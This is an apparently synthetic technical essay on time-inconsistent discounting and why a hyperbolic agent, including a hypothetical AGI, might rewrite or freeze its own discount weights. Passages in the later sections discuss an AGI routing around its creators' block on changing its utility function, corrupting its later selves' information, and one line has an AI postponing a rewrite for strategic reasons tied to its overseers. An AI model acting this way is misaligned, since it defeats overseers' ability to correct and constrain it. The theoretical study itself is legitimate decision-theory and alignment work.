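# Self-modification incentives created by time-inconsistent discounting

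## Why an agent can disagree with its own later choices

Discounting means weighting rewards by when they arrive, usually giving later rewards less weight. Under some discounting rules, which economists call time-inconsistent, an agent will later want to drop the plan it now thinks best, even if it learns nothing new. An agent that foresees this change of mind has a reason to prevent it, and one way to do so is to rewrite its own program or preferences, if it can. An agent with a time-consistent rule doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself.

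Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between 110 dollars tomorrow and 100 dollars today, they take the 100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that this reversal need not involve any error. An agent that maximises its discounted reward perfectly on both dates will still reverse its choice if its discount function has the right shape.

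Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's preference between two payments as they get closer, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) notes. Suppose an agent can have 100 dollars on day 30 or 110 dollars on day 31, and gives a payment t days away the weight 1/(1+t), which is far steeper than most people's discounting but easy to compute with. On day 0, the 100 dollars is worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the 110 dollars is worth 110/32, about 3.44, so the agent prefers the larger payment. On day 30, the 100 dollars is worth 100 and the 110 dollars is worth only 55. The preference changes when the smaller payment is nine days away and both are worth exactly 10.

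The agent can do this arithmetic on day 0 too. If it leaves the choice to its day-30 self, it will get the payment it now values at $3.23 instead of the one it now values at $3.44, so it would pay up to 21 cents today for a device that commits it to the larger payment. The device should be hard to undo, because the day-30 self would pay up to $45 to get out of it.

### Rewards, policies and weights

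Lattimore and Hutter work in discrete steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. The environment gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action, and a policy gives an action for every possible history. Once the agent has fixed on a policy π, every future step t has an expected reward R_t(π), and at time k the agent values the policy at

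V_k(π) = Σ_{t ≥ k} d^k_t · R_t(π)

At time k, the agent gives weight d^k_t to a reward at time t. The weights for a single k form the discount vector d^k, and the vectors for k = 1, 2, 3, ... are the columns of the discount matrix. Only the relative sizes of the weights within a vector matter, because doubling them all doubles the value of every policy and doesn't change how the policies rank.

Rewards may depend on the whole history, so an agent can change its choices over time without disagreeing with its earlier self. For example, a diner who likes pizza best but hates eating the same thing two nights in a row will plan on the first night to order something else on the second, and then do so.

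Most familiar discounting rules are sliding, meaning that the weight depends only on the delay, so the agent restarts the same curve at every step. Geometric discounting multiplies the weight by a fixed factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each further step. One justification is that an agent should weigh the future this way if it dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and cares about nothing afterwards. Hyperbolic discounting gives a delay of n steps the weight 1/(1 + κn), where a smaller κ makes the agent more farsighted. The quasi-hyperbolic rule gives the present the weight 1 and a delay of n steps the weight β·δ^n. With β below 1, the present gets a bonus over everything else, and the rest of the future follows a geometric curve. Phelps and Pollak introduced this rule in 1968, and O'Donoghue and Rabin used it to study procrastination in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). An agent with a constant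 horizon counts the next H steps in full, including the present one, and ignores the rest. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead work this way.

Under fixed-lifetime discounting, the agent gives full weight to every reward up to some calendar date and none to rewards after it. The date does not move as the agent approaches it, so this discounting is not sliding.

| Rule | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 3 relative to time 2, judged at time 1 | The same, judged at time 2 |
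|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Constant horizon, H = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed lifetime, ending after time 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The four middle columns show the weights that the agent at time 1 gives to rewards at times 1 to 4. The last two columns show whether the agent at time 1 and the agent at time 2 can disagree about which to prefer, a reward at time 2 or another at time 3.

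### The test for time consistency

A discount matrix is time-consistent if, in every environment, the discount vectors of all the agent's selves pick out the same optimal policies. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that this holds exactly when each later vector is a rescaling of the first on the dates still ahead. In symbols, for each time k there is a positive number a_k such that

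d^k_t = a_k · d^1_t for every t ≥ k.

Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of r at time 2 and a reward of 1 at time 3. A self prefers the earlier reward if r is greater than its weight on time 3 divided by its weight on time 2, the ratio in the table's last columns. For the hyperbolic agent, this threshold is 0.67 at time 1 and 0.50 at time 2, so if r is 0.6, the time-1 self prefers to wait but the time-2 self takes the earlier reward. The same disagreement can arise for any two dates on which two selves have different ratios, because some r lies between their thresholds. If all the ratios agree, the later vector is the earlier one multiplied by a positive constant, which doesn't change the order of any two policies.

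Consistency depends on the whole matrix, so it can't be determined from the shape of a single discount curve. An agent with the hyperbolic row 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 would be perfectly consistent if every later self gave these same weights to the same calendar dates. The inconsistency arises because the agent restarts the curve at each step. An agent that discounts geometrically at every moment can still be inconsistent, for instance if its discount factor is 0.9 at time 1 and 0.95 from time 2 on.

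Discount rates can vary with time without making an agent's preferences inconsistent, though short accounts of the subject sometimes blur this. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, credit the literature's founding paper with showing that discount rates that vary with time lead to inconsistent preferences, which is too broad. An agent with a fixed lifetime has consistent preferences, although it doesn't discount rewards at all until that lifetime ends and gives later rewards no weight. Power discounting is also consistent. It gives the reward at date t the weight 1/t^β, with β above 1, and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

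An agent that passes the test could also do without discounting. If we multiply each reward by its weight in d^1 and treat the product as the agent's utility, all its selves maximise the same undiscounted sum. If an agent fails the test, no single utility function could represent all its selves.

Among sliding discount rules, only the geometric one is time-consistent. A rule is sliding if the self at time 2 gives date t+1 the weight that the self at time 1 gave date t, so d^2_{t+1} = d^1_t. Consistency requires d^2_{t+1} = a_2 · d^1_{t+1}, where a_2 doesn't depend on t. Together these give d^1_{t+1} = d^1_t / a_2, so each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, 1/a_2.

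*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) was the first to find that an agent can disagree with its own later choices. It studied a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over continuous time. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will stand by that decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed. Strotz distinguished the remoteness of a date from the date itself. A person may care more about drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is a birthday. The birthday matters as much in January as in August, so it doesn't upset any plans.

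Later work separates the two conditions in his result. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) presents geometric discounting as the narrow overlap of two independent properties. One is dependence on delay alone, and the other is multiplicativity, which means that the weight over a long delay is the product of the weights over its parts. Multiplicativity is another form of the consistency condition. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits Burness (1976) with an equivalent condition for continuous time, so Lattimore and Hutter's contribution is mainly the setting, in which agents act step by step in stochastic environments and their discount vectors may change with age in any way.

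An agent's later choices can also depart from its plan for reasons unrelated to discounting. Kydland and Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker with a fixed objective can fall short of it by choosing what is best at each moment, because the public anticipates its choices. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) covers agents whose preferences depend on the state they are in.

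### Naive, sophisticated and bound agents

How an agent responds to disagreement with its later selves depends on how it expects them to behave. Strotz described a "spendthrift" who never notices the conflict and replans at every moment, and two strategies for a person who does notice it. That person can precommit, by removing future options or attaching a penalty to them, or plan consistently, by choosing the best plan that later selves will actually follow. According to Tyson, the terms "naive" for agents who don't notice the conflict and "sophisticated" for those who do seem to come from a 1968 paper by Robert Pollak.

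A naive agent can end up with the worst possible outcome. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can either stop and collect a reward or continue at each step. The reward for stopping rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent with a constant horizon of two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, weighs them equally and continues, planning to stop next time. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and continues again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never stops and collects nothing. A geometric agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stops at the third step for a reward of 3/4, as it planned from the start.

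This is a worst case, and worst cases matter to the test for consistency because it covers all environments. Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious problems of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs with a fixed search depth, presumably because few strategic games give rewards in this pattern. They also prove a limit on regret, which is the value of the time-1 self's best plan minus the value of what its naive successors bring about, both by the time-1 weights. Regret cannot exceed the sum of the gaps between successive discount vectors, counted up to the date after which rewards have hardly any weight for the time-1 self. For an agent that uses the weights 0.9^t but can look only 50 steps ahead, this limit is about 0.05, while the most any policy could earn is about 9. Since regret is also the most value that the time-1 self would give up for full control over those successors, rounding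 errors and a long but limited lookahead give an agent almost no motive to interfere with itself.

A naive agent would not interfere with its later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that only sophisticated people want to commit themselves to fewer options, because a naive person never worries about what tomorrow's self will choose. They take alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that people have some foresight, while the smoker who is always going to quit tomorrow suggests that people do not have enough. Inconsistent discounting alone therefore gives an agent no incentive to modify itself. The agent must also predict its later choices and have some means of changing them.

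*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) says time inconsistency is an artifact of bad planning because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This is true only of a naive agent. A sophisticated agent knows on day 0 that it will take the 100 dollars on day 30, and it still prefers the 110.

A sophisticated agent that cannot bind its later selves has to settle for a plan they will accept. Strotz thought he could find this plan by replacing the true discount curve with the geometric curve that has the same slope at the present moment, but Pollak showed that his analysis was flawed. In the modern treatment, which *Who Are I* (2021) restates, the agent's selves are players in a game, and the plan is an equilibrium that none of them wants to depart from (a subgame-perfect policy, in Lattimore and Hutter's version).

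An agent that can bind its later selves can make them follow the plan it prefers now, even if they would have chosen differently. Strotz held that a person who faces no uncertainty will always prefer to do this, even if they must give something up for it. He took his own salary in twelve instalments when he could have taken it in nine and earned the interest. He thought such arrangements were rare because people who do not know their future tastes and opportunities will also give something up to keep their options open. This reason for staying flexible is weaker for an agent that can fix its entire policy, since a policy already specifies how to respond to every possible piece of news. It still applies if the agent cannot work out all those responses in advance.

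### What the agent can change

The formula for V_k(π) has three parts that an agent might rewrite, and each affects the day-30 self with its 100 dollars differently.

The agent can change its policy so that on day 30 it waits for the larger payment, regardless of which payment its discount weights then rank higher. This determines the choices the new policy covers, but the agent's earlier and later preferences still conflict, so a later self that regains control of the policy will want to change it back.

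The agent can instead change its utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome. To make the day-30 self wait, the change has to lower the value of 100 dollars in hand to below 55. Unless the agent limits the change to a very narrow case, it will also distort other decisions about money in hand, on which the two selves may have agreed.

An agent can remove the cause of the disagreement by freezing its discount function, which means that its later selves keep the day-0 weights. Those weights are 1/31 for day 30 and 1/32 for day 31, so the day-30 self would prefer the 110 dollars. By Lattimore and Hutter's criterion, it would also agree with the day-0 self about everything else, in any environment.

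Strotz saw a version of this difference in people. He supposed that most of us start out with steep, inconsistent discount curves and learn thrift from our parents. In some people, this training makes the curve itself geometric, so they never feel a need to restrict their own future choices. Others learn only to behave consistently. They keep their original curve and sometimes act on it, in what Strotz called splurges, binges and extravagances.

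## A hyperbolic agent that rewrites its discount function

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) ask what a hyperbolic discounter would do if it could edit its own preferences. Their agent is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They treat its discount weights as part of its utility function, so changing the weights changes the function.

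The agent gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1+t). On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. The Monday self values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it wants to wait. The Tuesday self values them at 16 and 15, and takes the 16. The Monday self would therefore give up to 2 units of reward on Monday for a rewrite that makes the Tuesday self wait.

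The size of this incentive depends on what the agent expects to be offered. If the smaller payment stays at 16, both selves prefer it when the larger payment is below 24, and both prefer to wait when the larger payment is above 32. They disagree only in between, where the rewrite is worth 8 less than a third of the larger payment, rising from zero at 24 to nearly 2.67 just below 32. Even a steep discounter therefore has no reason to rewrite itself if its choices all fall outside such ranges, though it has a strong reason if they often fall inside. If the agent expects to choose between 16 immediately and 30 a day later on each of the ten days after Monday, a single rewrite is worth about 15.8 to the Monday self.

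The example also assumes that the agent can't borrow. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money geometrically, whatever its tastes. On Tuesday, such an agent could choose the 30 and borrow against it, getting more than 16 at any interest rate below 87.5% a day. The two selves would then agree on which payment to take but still disagree about how fast to spend the money. So the 16 and the 30 are best understood as amounts of utility, which the agent can't move from one day to another.

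### Freezing Monday's weights

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AGI would normally protect its utility function, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. He allowed some exceptions for dealings with other agents. For example, an AGI vulnerable to blackmail might give itself a visible dislike of giving in. Miller and Yampolskiy extend these exceptions to the AGI's later selves, which are also agents whose behaviour it would like to improve.

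The change helps against a blackmailer only if the blackmailer notices it, whereas rewriting the Tuesday self works even if nobody knows. Miller and Yampolskiy, with Olle Häggström, returned to bargaining in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which describes environments where an AGI would abandon almost all of its original utility function to get better treatment from its peers. An agent that freezes its discount function, by contrast, keeps everything the Monday self wants. It edits its program because its preferences would otherwise change, so this case is closer to Omohundro's rule than to his exceptions.

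Before the rewrite, the agent maximises the sum of U(r_t)/(1+t), where r_t is the amount of resources it consumes t periods from now and U gives the utility of consuming them. Miller and Yampolskiy propose that it should instead maximise

Σ_{t ≥ 0} U(r_t) / (1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. On Monday m is 0 and nothing changes. On Tuesday m is 1, so a reward that day has the weight 1/2 and a reward on Wednesday has the weight 1/3. The Tuesday self now values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, exactly as the Monday self did, and waits.

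Each day that passes brings every future date one day closer and raises m by one, so t + m stays the same and each date keeps the weight it had on Monday. The later discount vectors are therefore identical to the first on the dates still ahead, so the agent meets Lattimore and Hutter's criterion for time consistency. It also has no reason to rewrite its discount function again, because its later selves already agree with it.

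The rewrite makes the agent more patient over time. The weight of the next period relative to the present is (1+m)/(2+m), which starts at 1/2 and approaches 1.

| Periods since the rewrite | Weight of the present | Weight of the next period | Next period relative to the present | Reward next period that matches 100 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 200 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 150 |
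| 9 | 1/10 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 110 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 1/101 | 100/101 | 101 |

Without the rewrite, the agent would demand 200 on each of these days. *A hypothesis concerning discounting* (abramdemski, 2012), a short LessWrong post, had already described the result of such a rewrite. According to the post, a hyperbolic agent with perfect control over itself would fix its hyperbola to one point in time, and its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life. The post is about people, and suggests that our dislike of inconsistency may produce a rough version of the same effect as we mature.

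The flattening also appears when we rescale the weights so that the present always counts as 1. A delay of t periods then has the weight 1/(1 + t/(1+m)), which is the ordinary hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + κt) with κ = 1/(1+m). Nine days after the rewrite (m = 9), the agent has the same weights as a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.1. In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen (2008) uses this same curve as an example of weights that could belong to either a consistent or an inconsistent agent. An observer who saw the agent's weights only on that day couldn't tell whether it had frozen them.

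The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so if the agent lives forever, any policy that earns a steady positive utility has infinite value, and the formula cannot rank such policies. Setting a final date or using slightly steeper weights, such as 1/(1+t)^1.1, solves this problem. The agent can freeze its weights in the same way in either case.

### Why the successor does not discount geometrically

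A hyperbolic agent that can rewrite its discount function can become consistent without becoming a geometric discounter, by attaching its weights to dates instead of delays. People who discuss hyperbolic agents often say that such an agent would turn itself into a geometric discounter, because it wants to be consistent and only geometric discounting is consistent. But geometric discounting is the only consistent rule only among those that depend on delay alone.

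A geometric successor would sometimes act against the preferences of the self that created it. Suppose the agent expects a choice between 16 tomorrow and 25 the day after. The present self values these at 8 and 8.33, so it prefers to wait. Tomorrow, a successor with a discount factor of 0.6 would value the 25 at only 15, so it would take the 16.

A better factor would fix this case but not all cases. The Monday self weights Wednesday 2/3 as much as Tuesday, Thursday 3/4 as much as Wednesday, and Friday 4/5 as much as Thursday, and no single factor can match all these ratios. Suppose the agent will have to choose between 7 on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday, and then between 7 on Wednesday and 10 on Thursday. The Monday self prefers to take the 7 in the first choice (3.5 against 3.33) and wait for the 10 in the second (2.33 against 2.5). A geometric successor has to treat the two choices alike.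 It takes the 7 both times if its factor is below 0.7 and waits both times if its factor is above 0.7, so one of its choices always goes against the Monday self's preference.

A geometric rewrite could still be better than none. A factor of 0.6 is enough to make the Tuesday self wait for the 30 in the original example, so the Monday self would accept that rewrite if no other were available and it expected to face no other choices. But the same rewrite could make other choices worse. Suppose the Tuesday choice is between 16 at once and 1,000 twenty days later. The original agent would prefer to wait on both Monday and Tuesday. A successor with a factor of 0.6 would value the 1,000 at less than 0.04 and take the 16.

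The common claim is nearly right for a quasi-hyperbolic agent, which may explain some of the claim's appeal. The agent's weights already follow a geometric curve after the first step, so if an agent with δ = 0.9 freezes its current weights, all its later selves will discount geometrically with the factor 0.9. Only the self that makes the rewrite still gives extra weight to its own present.

abramdemski's post also describes a different way to end the disagreement, in which the present self accepts the preferences of its later selves. Someone who expects to discount steeply tomorrow can decide to discount just as steeply between all future dates, as in the advice to seize the day. The post suggests that people could settle on any discount factor in this way. This does lead to geometric discounting, but a hyperbolic agent that judged the change by its present weights would reject it in favour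 of freezing them.

### The date of the rewrite

If the agent cannot rewrite itself until Tuesday, it freezes different weights. The Tuesday self gives Tuesday a weight of 1 and Wednesday a weight of 1/2, so it takes the 16. The agent is as consistent from then on as one that froze its weights on Monday, but it has different preferences.

The difference can persist after the first choice. On Wednesday, an agent that froze its weights on Monday gives Thursday 3/4 of the weight of Wednesday, while one that froze them on Tuesday gives it 2/3. If they can have 7 on Wednesday or 10 on Thursday, the first waits and the second takes the 7. A one-day difference in when they froze their weights matters less as time passes. Counting Monday as day 0, on day 99 the first agent gives the next day 100/101 of the weight of the current day, and the second gives it 99/100. But an agent that first gains the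 ability to rewrite itself on day 99 will start from a ratio of 1/2. We therefore can't predict a hyperbolic agent's long-run preferences from its discount function alone, because they also depend on when it gains that ability.

The starting point of the count matters for the same reason. Miller and Yampolskiy define m as the time since the rewrite, but later describe preferences that depend on the time since the AGI was created. These are the same only if the agent rewrites itself when it is created. If it rewrites itself nine days later and counts from its creation, it will immediately give the next day 10/11 of the weight of the present, although the self making the change thinks the right figure is 1/2. That self would do better to count from the date of the rewrite. A later self that edits its utility function for some other reason also has to avoid resetting m to zero, because that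 would bring back the steep part of the curve.

### Reasons to delay or forgo the rewrite

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the Monday self cannot find the Tuesday choice acceptable, because that would contradict the weights we said it had. The agent therefore has something to gain from the rewrite, but the gain may not be enough to make it go through with the change. They give six reasons why the agent might wait or never do it.

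Even if the agent's creators have prevented it from changing its utility function, its incentive is unchanged. The Monday self would still give up as much as 2 for some other way to make the Tuesday self wait.

The agent may also not want to change its discount function. If its utility function includes a direct penalty for modifying itself, the agent weighs that penalty against the benefit of the rewrite. In the Monday example, a penalty above 2 is enough to prevent it. Miller and Yampolskiy think an agent could be reluctant even without a penalty. They imagine someone who most wants to marry an extremely charitable person, but who dislikes how such people put strangers ahead of friends and family. This person might refuse to edit out the dislike, because they would then no longer mind being neglected by someone they love.

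In this example, though, the person has two desires at once, and removing either would change what they value now. Freezing the discount function keeps the Monday self's ranking of outcomes and changes only the later selves, so the comparison gives the Monday self little reason to hesitate.

An agent that can easily bind its later self in some other way doesn't need the rewrite. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information that self receives. The later self would know what its past self wanted, that their preferences mostly agree, and that its past self was the better decision-maker, so it might follow the old plan to avoid a serious mistake. This couldn't work on Tuesday, when even a weakened self can see that 16 is more than 15. The method works only for choices that are too hard for the later self but that the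 earlier self could work out in advance. Miller and Yampolskiy acknowledge that it fails if the later self will face too many situations to plan for, and that a less intelligent self may decide badly. Simpler devices, such as an account that pays out only on Wednesday, avoid these dangers and may be easier than a rewrite if the agent expects only one conflict. If it expects ten, it would need a device for each, while one rewrite would cover them all.

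An AI under human supervision might also postpone the rewrite for strategic reasons related to its overseers rather than to its discounting.

The agent may lose too much if it rewrites its discount function immediately. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that has just become vastly more intelligent and is racing to capture resources across the universe. Because the universe is expanding, every nanosecond the AGI spends editing its preferences puts some of those resources permanently out of reach. This gives it a reason to delay the rewrite, but only until capturing resources no longer depends on its attention.

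Hyperbolic discounting can itself produce a longer delay, even if the cost of a rewrite never changes. In the earlier example, the agent will choose on day 30 between 100 dollars at once and 110 dollars on day 31. If a rewrite costs 10 cents on any day, it is worth making on day 0, when its value to the agent is 21 cents. But 10 cents tomorrow counts for only half as much as 10 cents today, so the day-0 self would rather leave the job to the day-1 self, which would rather leave it to the day-2 self. The rewrite is still worth 13 cents on day 19, but less than 8 cents on day 20. A sophisticated agent foresees that its day-20 self won't pay, and rewrites itself on day 19. An agent that keeps expecting tomorrow's self to do it will miss the chance. Even the sophisticated agent ends up with the day-19 weights, which agree with the day-0 weights about these two payments but not about everything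 else.

The last reason comes from relativity. The rewrite needs a measure of elapsed time, and clocks run at different rates if they move at different speeds or are in different gravitational fields. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an AGI that sends a copy of itself to another solar system at high speed. If 99 periods pass at home and only 9 for the copy, then when the copy returns, it needs 110 in the next period to give up 100 now, while the original needs only 101. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that a partly constrained later self might travel fast, or stay near a black hole, to influence how much time counts as having passed.

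The agent can avoid the disagreement between copies by choosing one clock, such as the one at home, and having every copy work out the time on it. A self whose weights are completely frozen also has no motive to cheat. It may still travel to bring a reward closer by its own clock, if its weights refer to that clock, but the Monday self would have approved of the trip for the same reason. A later self does have a motive to cheat if it keeps its own preferences and is held back only by a rule about elapsed time. Time dilation is therefore a reason to specify the clock carefully, but hardly a reason to give up the rewrite. Geometric discounters don't face this difficulty after a reunion, because they give the next period the same relative weight however much time has passed.

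### The advice to designers

Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to give the AGI time-consistent preferences. They say this would make it somewhat easier to align the AGI's values with humanity's, since a time-inconsistent AGI is not even aligned with its own future self.

They think an AGI could easily turn out inconsistent if nobody makes this choice. An AGI that takes its preferences from people may inherit their inconsistency. If its utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, they consider inconsistency almost certain, because most ways of discounting the future are inconsistent. This last inference is weak, because the number of possible inconsistent discount functions doesn't determine how likely a given process is to produce one, and an agent that doesn't discount at all, or that attaches its weights to dates, is consistent. Their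 claim that rationality wouldn't rule out inconsistency is stronger. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences at a given moment are complete and transitive and it acts on them, and the Monday and Tuesday selves both meet this definition.

Designers can follow the advice without using geometric discounting. They could give an AGI a fixed final date, or freeze a hyperbolic curve themselves on the day they switch it on. A frozen agent also grows more patient over time, which is another reason to take the advice. A designer might choose steep hyperbolic discounting to keep an AGI from planning far ahead, but if the AGI can freeze its discount weights, this limit will weaken with every period.

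### Models of costly preference change

Miller and Yampolskiy wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had modelled an agent that could make its time-inconsistent preferences consistent, perhaps at a cost. They thought this was because people can't change their preferences very much. Economists had already modelled several kinds of costly preference change, though not quite this kind.

Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, divide a person into a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves that care only about the present period. At the start of each period, the long-run self can change the short-run self's preferences, at a utility cost to both, and the short-run self then acts on the resulting preferences. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the outcome is the same as if a single agent maximised its long-run utility minus a cost of self-control. They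 thus modelled costly preference change fifteen years before Miller and Yampolskiy's paper. But their long-run self discounts geometrically, so it never disagrees with its own later plans. The model also doesn't let it fix the short-run preferences permanently, so it must incur the cost again in every period.

*Optimal Policy and Inconsistent Preferences* (Chesterley, 2015) comes closer to this case, because the agent that changes its preferences is itself inconsistent. It discounts quasi-hyperbolically, and the strength of its present bias depends on how much self-control it exerts. Some agents save more than they otherwise would, partly to have better preferences later. Others consume more, which makes them care less about the future and so consume still more, and some use up all their wealth. When preferences respond to behaviour, then, an agent can become less consistent as well as more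 consistent. The agent in Miller and Yampolskiy's paper doesn't run this risk, because it chooses its new weights directly.

Galperti and Strulovici (2015), in *Anticipations and Endogenous Present Bias*, credit Becker and Mulligan (1997) with the idea that people can invest in changing their discount factor, for example through education. Doing so may make a person more patient without making them more time-consistent.

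In *Optimal Discounting* (Noor and Takeoka, 2022), the current self must make a cognitive effort to empathise with its future selves. It makes more effort when more is at stake, so it is more patient about larger rewards. This effort changes how the current self weighs the future, while a freeze changes how later selves do. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people choose the worldviews by which they will judge their experiences. They differ in "mindset flexibility", which determines how they weigh their current worldview against the one they expect to have. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent has no such flexibility, since it judges the rewrite entirely by its present weights. An agent that also gave some weight to Tuesday's view would gain less from making the Tuesday self wait.

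None of these models includes a hyperbolic agent that pays once to fix the weights of all its later selves. *Overcompensating for Present Bias* (Bayer, 2025) seems to address a similar case, in which an agent that knows about its present bias can correct its weights to geometric ones. But the agent's original weights are 1, βδ and β²δ², which are already geometric, with the factor βδ. With Bayer's values of β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the agent has a consistent discount factor of 0.63 and makes itself act as if the factor were 0.9. This lowers its welfare by about 3.9% by its original preferences, but any consistent agent would lose by following weights other than its own. A true quasi-hyperbolic agent with the same β and δ has the weights 1, 0.63 and 0.567. It would gain by making its next self use the factor 0.9, and would lose only if it also applied that factor to its own present choice.

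## An agent that anticipates or binds its later selves

In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, the Monday self could either rewrite the Tuesday self or accept the Tuesday self's choice of the 16. Most agents also make other choices in the meantime, and they can take their later selves into account when they do. The value of a rewrite is then only its improvement over the best result the agent can get by planning around those selves.

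Lattimore and Hutter study this kind of planning as a game with one player for each time step. The player at time k chooses only that step's action and tries to maximize the sum of rewards weighted by its own discount vector d^k. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at time 1 and get nothing more, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at time 2 and get nothing more, or take 1 at time 2 and 3 at time 3. The time-1 self weights rewards at times 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2, while the time-2 self weights rewards at times 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

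| Rewards at times 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the time-1 self | Value to the time-2 self, from time 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues at time 1 because it expects to get the last sequence, worth 9. At time 2 it prefers to take the 3, so the time-1 self gets only 5. (Both versions of the paper misprint the time-2 self's comparison as 9 > 9 instead of 9 > 6, with d^1 in place of d^2 on one side.) A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, reasoning from the last choice to the first. It sees that continuing would bring it 5, so it takes the 4 at time 1, which is worth 8.

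An agent that can rewrite its time-2 self can safely continue, and gets 9 minus the loss from making the rewrite. The rewrite is worthwhile only if that loss is less than 1 by the time-1 self's weights, which is half a unit of reward at time 1. Before subtracting the loss, the agent gains 4 over the naive outcome, but it can get 3 of those 4 just by foreseeing what its later self will do.

The time-2 self also gains from the rewrite. A sophisticated agent that can't bind its time-2 self takes the 4, which leaves the time-2 self with nothing, while a bound time-2 self gets a sequence worth 6 by its original weights. A promise to wait would not be enough, because the time-2 self prefers 9 to 6 once it has the choice.

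Freezing the time-1 weights would solve the problem, since the time-2 self would then assign a value of 3 to taking the 3 and a value of 7 to waiting. A smaller edit would also work. If the time-2 self's weight on time 2 stays at 3, raising its weight on time 3 from 1 to anything above 2 would make it wait.

The agent could also remove the temptation. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who becomes short-sighted in the evenings and pours the alcohol away in the morning. They describe the solution of their game as a formal version of such precommitment, but in the game the present self can influence later selves only through the effects of its own action, so it can precommit only if the environment offers an action that does so. We can add a rewrite to the game as one more action at time 1 that subtracts some reward. A sophisticated agent will then choose it whenever it subtracts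 less than 1.

Without such an action, a sophisticated agent may make choices that no single set of weights could explain. Lattimore and Hutter prove this by choosing at random between the example above and a version in which stopping at time 2 gives 1 instead of 3. In the altered version, the later self values waiting at 6 and stopping at 3, so it waits. The earlier self therefore continues, which it values at 9. The agent chooses 4, 0, 0 over 1, 1, 3 in the original version and makes the opposite choice in the altered one, although both sequences are possible in both. An agent that had bound its later self would get 1, 1, 3 in either version.

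### Subgame-perfect policies

Backward induction produces a subgame-perfect policy, one from which no single self would gain by departing alone. Write V_t(π, h) for the value of policy π to the self at time t after the history h. The policy π is subgame-perfect if, for every time t and every history h up to that time,

V_t(π, h) ≥ V_t(π′, h)

for every policy π′ that differs from π only in its choices at time t. The condition includes histories that the agent never reaches if it follows π. In the example, a sophisticated agent never gets to make the time-2 choice, but it takes the 4 because of what it would do there.

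Backward induction needs a last choice to start from, and an agent that runs forever has none. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a subgame-perfect policy exists anyway. They cut the environment off after step n by setting all later rewards to zero, and use backward induction to find a subgame-perfect policy π_n for the shortened version. The agent has finitely many actions and observations, so there are only finitely many ways to behave at the first step, and infinitely many of the policies π_1, π_2, π_3 and so on must share one of them. Infinitely many of those also agree on the second step, and so on. Continuing in this way defines a complete policy π, and we can pick out a sequence of the π_n that agree with π for longer and longer. (This is the step that uses compactness, a property of the space of policies.)

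The last step is to show that π is subgame-perfect. Suppose some self could gain a fixed amount by departing from π. Rewards in the distant future make almost no difference to that self, so it would also gain by departing from a π_n that agrees with π for long enough. This is impossible, because π_n is subgame-perfect in its own shortened environment.

The argument requires the distant future to matter less and less to every self. This is true in every environment if the discount weights have a finite sum. Plain hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so for them it is true only if the available rewards shrink toward zero over time.

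### An agent with two equilibria

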